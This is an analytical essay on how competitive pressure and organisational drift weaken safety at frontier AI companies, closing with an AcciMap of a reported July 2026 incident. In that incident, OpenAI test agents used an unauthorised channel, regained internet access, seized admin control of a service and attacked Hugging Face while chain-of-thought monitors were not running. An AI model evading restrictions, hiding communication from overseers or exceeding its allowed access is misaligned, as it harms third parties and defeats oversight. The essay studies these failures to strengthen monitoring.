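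The older model remains useful. Kroll and colleagues would say that people, incentives and organisations still determine how a company uses its technology, and people still make the decisions to release a model or shorten a test. But an investigator who looked only at the release decision, as one might look at a ferry's departure, would miss much of what matters.

### Two decision-makers and Rasmussen's checklist

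Rasmussen's checklist for any decision-maker covers objectives, information, competence and commitment. A government testing body and the executive who approves a release fall short of it in different ways.

The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Its name combines two objectives, promoting a technology and setting standards for it, much as British officials had to promote beef while protecting consumers. It has also lacked a firm legal basis. In June 2026 a congressional committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Roll Call, 2026).

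The centre depends partly on developers' cooperation for information, because the federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what information the framework entitled the centre to receive.

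The centre's competence is also in doubt. It is "tiny" and has no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some of its tools come from private partners. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is sensible for a small agency to borrow expertise, but it still needs people who can tell whether a borrowed test measures the right thing.

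Doubts about commitment concern the centre's independence. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). This could help, since powerful people would learn of a worrying test result sooner. It could also let political aims affect which results the centre pursues. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which is happening.

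The executive who approves a release has clearer objectives, including an exact launch date, but must use judgement to decide what counts as "acceptable risk". Rasmussen noted that under general duties, safety becomes one criterion among several in ordinary business decisions. He saw this as a way to bring safety into everyday management, but it also means that the person weighing safety is answerable for the launch.

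The executive's information may be incomplete even if nobody hides anything. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, and that adversarial testers may record a finding without the authority to act on it. Tests also often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, according to Dobbe's summary of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts.

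A more expert executive could not fully make up for this either. The same experts found that AI developers lack the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. A ship's officer can calculate whether a load leaves the vessel stable, whereas an AI executive can learn that a model passed its tests but not how far it is from the boundary of safe operation.

Commitment is easiest to examine in companies' written frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on risk governance, which covers who is responsible for a risk, who can challenge a decision and who audits the result. The median score was 20 per cent. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive risk officer, seven scored zero for internal audit, and seven scored 10 per cent or less for having people who can push back on management. A company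 that adopted the best provisions in the industry would score 75 per cent, so much of what is missing already exists at some competitor. These scores assess only documents, and a company may have a working committee that its framework doesn't mention. Even so, an executive who is short of time can more easily skip hearing a challenge if no written rule requires it.

### How pressure becomes a constraint

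Rasmussen's levels help explain how government officials' worries can affect which tests an engineer runs. Suppose officials fear losing an AI race with a foreign rival and decide against a strict testing rule. Executives then know that no law will hold competitors back while their own company tests, so they set an early release date. The safety team has two weeks for a month's work and must choose which tests to drop. The officials could weigh a possible accident against national advantage, but the safety team sees only a deadline and has no authority to reopen that trade-off.

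Published accounts support parts of this chain. Barkett and colleagues note that governments have framed AI capability as a matter of national security and economic survival. Dobbe describes President Trump's orders of early 2025 as an attack on American regulatory structures that might have supported AI safety norms. He writes that large technology companies welcomed this deregulation just as Chinese models began to rival the best American ones.

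Companies also put pressure on the levels above them, and can help to create weak rules that they later treat as fixed features of their market. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argued that race dynamics add to lobbying for deregulation and help large providers to set de facto standards. One expert's comment is weak evidence, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported a concrete case, in which legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Rasmussen had mapped a close parallel in the 1990s in shipowners' influence on the bodies that set their standards.

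For the last step, from market to test schedule, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that respond to a rival's breakthrough with their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. It adds that public companies must show investors progress every quarter, while thorough safety work may take months or years. This is a general description of the industry. Showing that it happened in a particular case would require the original test plan, the date of the rival's announcement and a record of what the staff left out.

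National rivalry leads to short schedules only where officials decide that safety rules would make them lose the race and executives decide that a delay would make them lose the market. Three states passed frontier AI laws despite the rivalry with China, and OpenAI asked for one of them to be stronger. Rivalry can even be a reason for stricter control, since a government that regards AI as a strategic asset has cause to test it and guard it.

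## The pressures toward speed and lower cost at AI companies

Executives who fear that a delay will lose them the market have some reason to. Financial figures from 2026 help show how much reason they have, and give a rough measure of the cost gradient.

### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Its operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). It spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays the judgement that it "remains far off from profitability". Until it makes a profit, OpenAI depends on investors. It is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock market listing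 until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The need for revenue has led OpenAI to relax a limit it had set for itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort. Landymore recounts that the company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Avoiding advertising is not a safeguard against catastrophe, so the case shows only that a company can relax a public commitment when it is short of money.

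Anthropic's net loss makes its finances look worse than they are. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

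The pressure on Anthropic comes more from what it has promised to spend. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In November Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the listing and a private sale of stock together raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Even with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had, Anthropic has enough cash to cover less than a third of those commitments, so the rest must come from growth or new investors.

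Outside shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the law obliges Anthropic to balance profit against a stated public benefit. Shareholders can still sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise its next round of capital. Speed is also part of what Anthropic offered them. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise.

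### What a month's delay costs

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to twelve months. Taken literally, this means that a developer that makes no progress for a month loses between 6 and 11 per cent of its lead. According to the note, customers leave more slowly than benchmark scores change. It attributes 54 per cent of coding by businesses to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which it describes as so deeply built into their systems that they keep it even when a rival has a better model.

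New models arrive within months of each other. PitchBook's note from the second quarter of 2026 had Claude Opus 4.8 leading on a standard coding test, and by late October Mowshowitz was discussing users' complaints about Opus 5. In August, the commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that it was strange for the frontier to have gone quiet for a few weeks. He compared the lull to a motor race under a caution flag, though there was no formal agreement to slow down. The lull is evidence against constant acceleration, but Siegler's surprise at it is also evidence that the usual interval between releases had become short.

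Commercial positions can change within a quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery from a period of slower growth to demand for its more recent models and its business products, and The Straits Times also credits aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same months. Mowshowitz attributes this to a period when its models worked less well in practice than an impressive rival from OpenAI. People disliked several of Anthropic's models, though it had not been slow to release them, so a developer can also lose ground by shipping something that isn't good enough.

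These growth figures can be used to roughly estimate the revenue lost to a delay. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, or about 13 per cent a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, and every release had come a month later, revenue at any given time would have been about 12 per cent lower. Anthropic would have lost about $2 billion of its $16.8 billion for the quarter, and the same calculation for OpenAI gives about $1.3 billion. Both figures are probably too high for a single late release, since existing models would still attract customers. They could be too low if a large customer committed to a rival during the month.

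Neither sum would bankrupt its company. Anthropic has more than $100 billion in hand and could pay for a month of extra testing many times over. It is therefore some way from the boundary of economic failure in Rasmussen's diagram. The pressure on it comes from the growth that investors expect and the computing power it has agreed to buy. OpenAI has a smaller financial margin because it loses about $3.6 billion a month even when its releases are on time.

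### The effort gradient in AI work

The effort gradient, people's tendency to choose the easier way of working, is a separate pressure that exists even without competitors. Safety work at a frontier developer offers many shortcuts. Specialists can take months to build a good test for a dangerous ability, so it is easier to reuse last year's test. An engineer facing more AI-written code than anyone can read will be tempted to let a second AI model review it. Researchers whose experiments are repeatedly stopped by security alerts will ask for fewer alerts. Each shortcut saves labour and may be safe when someone first takes it.

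Documented cases are much harder to find than financial figures, since a prospectus includes a company's revenue and spending but not its unread alerts. Barkett and colleagues argue that developers under commercial pressure come to treat safety work as friction, and that those who urge caution must now make their case against those who urge speed. This argument is about incentives and does not show how a particular team changed its habits. They are more specific about Three Mile Island, where they say workarounds spread because there were too many routine anomalies for the organisation to keep treating each one as a possible crisis. This could happen without anyone being lazy or greedy.

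Anthropic estimates in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be violating its usage policies. On nine months' revenue, that would be roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. The figure may reflect a similar burden, since checking customers takes labour and turning them away costs money, so both gradients favour looking less closely. But Anthropic did look for violators, and some will get past any check. Showing whether enforcement was weakening would require the same estimate for several years, along with the number of staff doing the checking.

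When a company plans to automate its own research, Rasmussen's two gradients, toward less effort and toward lower cost, both push engineers to hand reviews to AI models. An engineer who does this saves effort and also advances the business plan, so a manager has little reason to object. Useful measures of drift would be the time a person spends reviewing each AI-written change and the share of alerts that anyone opens.

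### Rivalry between the United States and China

Competition between states adds to the cost gradient because it gives companies a way to justify speed publicly. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds, especially for military AI. In their account, companies present rapid adoption as a way for democracies "to maintain the lead", and the people who build the technology end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

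Khlaaf and Myers West answer with a case from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide what was acceptable. Rivalry with a hostile power evidently did not stop engineers from proposing a strict numerical limit. The comparison is imperfect because the superpowers were racing to build weapons and Starr's limit applied to power stations, whereas a frontier AI company may sell businesses the same model that a government wants for defence.

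Companies also cite their competitors as a reason not to slow down alone. Anthropic once pledged to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It has replaced that pledge with more flexible responses, and Semafor quotes an executive as reasoning that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also doubted that one company could slow down without regulators. The 2026 proposal to slow development deliberately is known as "pacing the frontier". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if others don't, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

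### Commercial reasons for caution

Some commercial pressures favor a slower pace. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argues that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that calls for a slower pace may be sincere, and adds that the extra time would help the leading developers strategically. If this is right, the cost gradient weakens whenever customers have more capability than they can use.

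A reputation for safety also has market value. The State of AI describes Anthropic's openness about existential risk as product differentiation, which helped the company recruit as well as sell. Coxon joined in 2026 because of that reputation and later told a newspaper that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Anthropic's prospectus describes the reputation as something the company could lose. Nolan reports a warning that if employees feel the company is not living up to its values, morale could fall and people could leave. The company's main asset is a few thousand specialists, so this risk gives it a substantial reason to take care.

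Fear of liability has made companies more explicit about risks. A prospectus that hides a known risk exposes the company to lawsuits, and Anthropic's names "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Disclosure protects the company against investors who later claim that nobody warned them, but it doesn't require any more safety testing. Caution can also hurt the company. The same prospectus warns that Anthropic's positions on safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

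### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Economists and philosophers have analyzed such pressures with game theory, the study of what each competitor should do given what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind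 who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is for both to choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. If both teams were at 0.9, the same cut would gain 0.009 and lose only 0.005, so both would keep cutting. In general, the equilibrium safety level for *n* teams is *s* = *μ*/(*en*),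 up to a maximum of 1.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. The second team could overtake it only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's lead in capability. The leader can therefore set its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that level is only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

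The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*, so these percentages are useful for showing how risk changes, not for forecasting it. Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and among many teams the winner is seldom weak. Risk also falls as *μ* rises, because skipping precautions then helps a team much less than skill does. Surprisingly, teams take the least risk when they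 know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether knowing only their own capability is more dangerous than knowing everybody's depends on enmity and *μ*.

### When knowing a rival's strength reduces risk

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and reached a different conclusion about information. In their model, two states compete and luck affects who wins. A number they call decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

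When capabilities become public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually less dangerous than private information. They note that the United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got, and that Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

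Whether frontier developers should disclose their capabilities to each other therefore depends on how decisive their race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and each AI model is largely an iteration of the last. But the 2026 market suggests low decisiveness, since OpenAI recovered within a quarter and Anthropic kept most of its customers through a weak quarter. Even so, a developer convinced that the first company to automate AI research will leave the others behind will act as though a small lead were decisive, even if it isn't.

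The effect of the gap between competitors also depends on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. If that holds, a wide American lead over China would lower the risk only if enmity between the two were low.

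### Choosing a risk or sliding into it

In race models, each team knows its safety level and accepts a certain chance of disaster because the alternative is worse for it. The people in Rasmussen's model never choose a level of risk, because nobody adds up the small savings that each of them makes. Barkett and colleagues make a similar distinction between the "amoral calculator", who weighs a violation and then commits it, and the NASA managers whom Vaughan described.

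Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach equilibrium through a "ratchet effect", with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. Safety spending would decline slowly under both this theory and Rasmussen's, so the two can look the same from outside.

Internal documents could help distinguish drift from a deliberate choice to take more risk. A company that chose the risk should have records in which someone compared it with the consequences of delay, whereas a company that drifted would have records in which staff wrote, in good faith, that its safeguards were still adequate. Changes in competition would provide another test. Teams that cut precautions because of a race should restore them when their lead widens or when a binding rule restrains their rivals. Drift caused by people trying to save effort should continue regardless, including in internal work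 that no rival sees. If investigators showed staff that a safeguard had become dangerously weak, people who had drifted should be alarmed and repair it, while those who had already accepted the risk would have no new reason to act.

Anthropic's abandoned pledge fits race theory better than Rasmussen's model. The company changed the policy openly and cited its competitors as a reason, and its prospectus shows that it knows the stakes. But race theory also assumes that a team knows its own safety level, *s*. No developer can calculate how close it is to the boundary of safe operation, so executives can knowingly accept more risk without knowing how much more.

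A deliberate change in policy can also make later drift easier. A fixed trigger for stopping is hard to cross without anyone noticing. If a company replaces it with a flexible policy, staff have to judge each case, and each judgement can become the standard for the next. An agreement that bound every developer would remove the reason to race, but staff would still have too much code to review and too many alerts to read.

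## How safeguards weaken without visible effect

When nobody reads an alert, usually no harm results, because the developer has other safeguards. But those safeguards also hide the fact that one has stopped working, which is the weakness Rasmussen saw in defence in depth. Protection can therefore fall far before an accident reveals the decline.

### Four safeguards and a clean record

Suppose a developer relies on four safeguards when it tests a dangerous model: training that discourages harmful behaviour, an isolated computer environment, automatic monitoring, and staff who read the logs. Each misses 10 per cent of dangerous events, and whether one safeguard misses an event does not affect whether the others do. The chance that an event gets past all four is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If each safeguard's miss rate triples to 30 per cent, that chance becomes 81 times as high,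 or 81 in 10,000.

The table shows what happens as the safeguards slip one after another, if the developer faces 100 dangerous events a year.

| Safeguards that have slipped to 30% | Accidents expected per year | Chance of no accident in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 9% |

With two safeguards weakened, the risk is nine times what it was, yet the developer still has a 76 per cent chance of three years without an accident. Its managers would learn very little from those three years. If they initially thought it equally likely that all four safeguards were sound or that two had weakened, the clean record should raise their confidence that all four were sound from 50 per cent to only 56. With two weakened safeguards, the chance of a clean record falls below 5 per cent only after 33 years. Barkett and colleagues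 point out that no frontier developer is much more than a decade old.

Staff could find the decline earlier by checking each safeguard separately. If the first one weakens, it misses about 30 events a year instead of 10. The second catches most of them, so staff can see the change by comparing the two sets of records. The last safeguard is harder to check because, when the other three work as designed, only one event in 1,000 reaches it, or one every ten years. It could stop working altogether and nobody would know unless staff ran drills.

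### When safeguards share a weakness

These figures hold only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in 1 event out of 100, something defeats all four at once, such as a password that opens them all or a mistaken belief about what the model can do. About 101 events in 10,000 then get through instead of 1, and the developer should expect roughly one accident a year instead of one a century. Tests of individual safeguards would hardly reveal the problem, since they would show each one missing 11 per cent of events instead of 10. Halving every safeguard's own miss rate would hardly help either, since the number getting through would fall only from 101 to 100.

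The Boeing 737 MAX had a closely related weakness. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. Barkett and colleagues recount that MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing expanded its authority during development, and someone judged each change acceptable. An engineer could judge one change correctly and still not notice how much now depended on one sensor.

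AI developers risk something similar when they have AI models check each other's work. Two reviewers built from the same model are likely to overlook the same faults, so the pair may give little more protection than one alone.

### Why safeguards slip and stay weak

Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms that could weaken safeguards and discourage anyone from restoring them: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They draw these from Vaughan and Dekker, and argue that all four now operate at frontier developers.

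Production pressure shifts the burden of proof from people who want to proceed to people who want to stop. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues trace that decision to a schedule that had already slipped several times. NASA had once required its engineers to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in AI companies. People inside an organization have trouble resisting it because, to show that something is unsafe, they often need results from the test that managers want to skip.

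A company under this kind of pressure can reassure itself with its record. When a model passes its tests and then operates without a disaster, Barkett and colleagues argue, people treat the outcome as proof that both the model and the tests were good. Each uneventful release also makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even though that model can do more. Three clean years are some evidence of safety, as the move from 50 to 56 per cent shows, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the inference from past success to safety logically invalid. But managers tend to give a clean record far more weight than that small shift justifies, and a clean record with one model is even weaker evidence about a more capable one.

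Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's division of labour and reporting lines unintentionally keep information from the people who need it. At Three Mile Island, operators did not systematically report the anomalies they worked around, so people with the authority to act never learned of them. For AI, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left frontier developers and said publicly that their employers put products first. This example fits structural secrecy poorly, because a researcher who resigns over leaders' priorities may well have told them about the danger, in which case they knew and gave it little weight.

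Independent oversight adds protection because an outside inspector is less likely to make the same mistakes as the company. That advantage shrinks as the inspector relies more on the company's data and judgement. The congressional investigation of the 737 MAX found that managers at the aviation regulator had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the aircraft. "Erosion" describes AI less well than aviation, since Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic. Oversight that barely exists has had little chance to erode, but the lack of it leaves the same gap in protection.

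Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are in a worse position than the organisations in their historical cases, because mechanisms that appeared separately in those cases appear together in AI. The contrast comes partly from their method, since they chose each case to illustrate a different mechanism. The Challenger disaster, for example, involved both production pressure and false assurance.

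Barkett and colleagues can show that conditions in AI are consistent with normalization of deviance, but they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since the full record of this kind of decline exists only after the failure. Researchers' departures and revised safety policies could equally come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The analogy with engineering is also imperfect, because an inspector can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, whereas people often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers openly, which NASA and Boeing did not do to the same degree. Barkett and colleagues believe that awareness will not prevent the decline while the organisational structures stay the same, but concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify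 empirically".

### OpenAI's warnings before the July 2026 incident

Dated internal records of an incident at OpenAI support some of these claims. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents undergoing hacking tests in July 2026 communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of what outsiders know about the people running the tests comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

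OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because they would have hidden the models' full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the agents worked in an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

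The first known warning to staff came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and found instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the same channel, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

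OpenAI reports the on-call staff's advice but not their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they expected signs of hacking during a hacking test and took the alert as evidence that the test was working, much as NASA's managers came to expect eroded seals.

The agents' activity overloaded an internal software service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about, and on 6 July OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw. This was a serious response to the problem they could see, but the leaders in charge did not know about the unauthorised channel or understand what communication between the agents meant. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the channel, a symptom they had not recognised. The tests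 resumed on 7 July, and by the following day the agents had a channel and internet access again.

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted it out of concern that the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events on 20 July. Hugging Face had noticed the damage before OpenAI did, although it had never agreed to serve as one of OpenAI's safeguards. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing what its agents had done.

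### Monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had another safeguard that might have helped. Its chain-of-thought monitors check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misconduct. Before July, these monitors covered many of the company's major training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests in this incident. OpenAI turned off the filters that block a model because it needed to measure full ability, but that does not explain the missing monitors, which can observe a model without interfering with the measurement.

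OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate what OpenAI's July monitors could have done, because investigators had since become better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

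If four safeguards each independently miss 10 per cent of events, removing two raises the number that get through from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has published OpenAI's real miss rates. But the example shows why it is odd that tests designed to draw out dangerous behaviour had fewer layers of protection than ordinary customers' use of OpenAI's products.

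The remaining layers also shared weaknesses. Many research tasks used the same credential for the same internal service, so one flaw there affected all of them. OpenAI stopped giving new research tasks this credential in early July. Containment and detection were also evidently less separate than a list of safeguards would suggest. Axios reports that the company secrets the agents could read on 19 July included credentials for the OpenAI cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day.

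The arithmetic also wrongly treats dangerous events as separate attempts. The agents could share discoveries, so when one found a gap, others could use it. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". It now says that every security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls.

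### An AcciMap of the incident

The following table places the main decisions and conditions on Rasmussen's levels. The last column separates what OpenAI has documented from what an analyst has to infer.

| Level | Decision or condition | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | No settled federal review of tests on models kept for internal use | No outside body was in a position to question the set-up | Inference |
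| Company | Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests | Early activity went unflagged | Documented |
| Company | Unclear rules for escalating strange model behaviour | The May observation did not inform the July response | Partly documented |
| Management | Tests resumed on 7 July after repairs | The agents had a new opportunity | Documented |
| Staff | On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | The agents kept their access until 5 July | Documented |
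| The hazardous work | Many tasks shared a credential and a software service | One flaw affected many tests | Documented |
| The hazardous work | Some tasks had never been solved, and agents could work on them for a very long time | Agents turned to unauthorised methods | OpenAI's analysis |

The last row is about the test, ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Its creators had said that some of the problems might be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their channel. Whoever chose the test and set the working time therefore influenced the outcome without making any decision about security.

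The top row is the weakest. Fortune (2026) reported that the unpublished federal testing framework, which was not final until August, calls for companies to submit a model 30 days before its release. A research model that will never be released seems to fall outside that request. Even a review of every internal model might have missed a flaw in a supporting software service.

The restart on 7 July is a better candidate for change than the 27 June decision, which seems the obvious choice in the map. The attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, so stopping the June test would have prevented it only if that had also led to a fuller investigation. If the leaders had known what staff saw in May and June, they would have had reason to ask whether closing known routes was enough for agents that kept finding new ones.

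The best time to investigate may have been May. The research model was partly trained while the unauthorised channel existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some models for working around their restrictions. An investigation then might have changed how the model behaved, as well as which systems it could reach.

Outsiders have not been able to check most of this map. METR's three-person investigation team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgements about drafting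 and redaction. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

State investigations may produce other evidence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. They have reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about another case, in which its agents exchanged messages through an outside website.

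### Changes to incident response

OpenAI concluded that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings had contributed to the incident. It paused some training and set out to rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will specify what behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. The restart rule most directly addresses what went wrong on 7 July, provided that whoever approves a restart must first see earlier warnings from other teams.

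OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, can use software tools. Severe alerts go to staff around the clock. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if nobody answered an alert, for example because the engineer was tired or absent.

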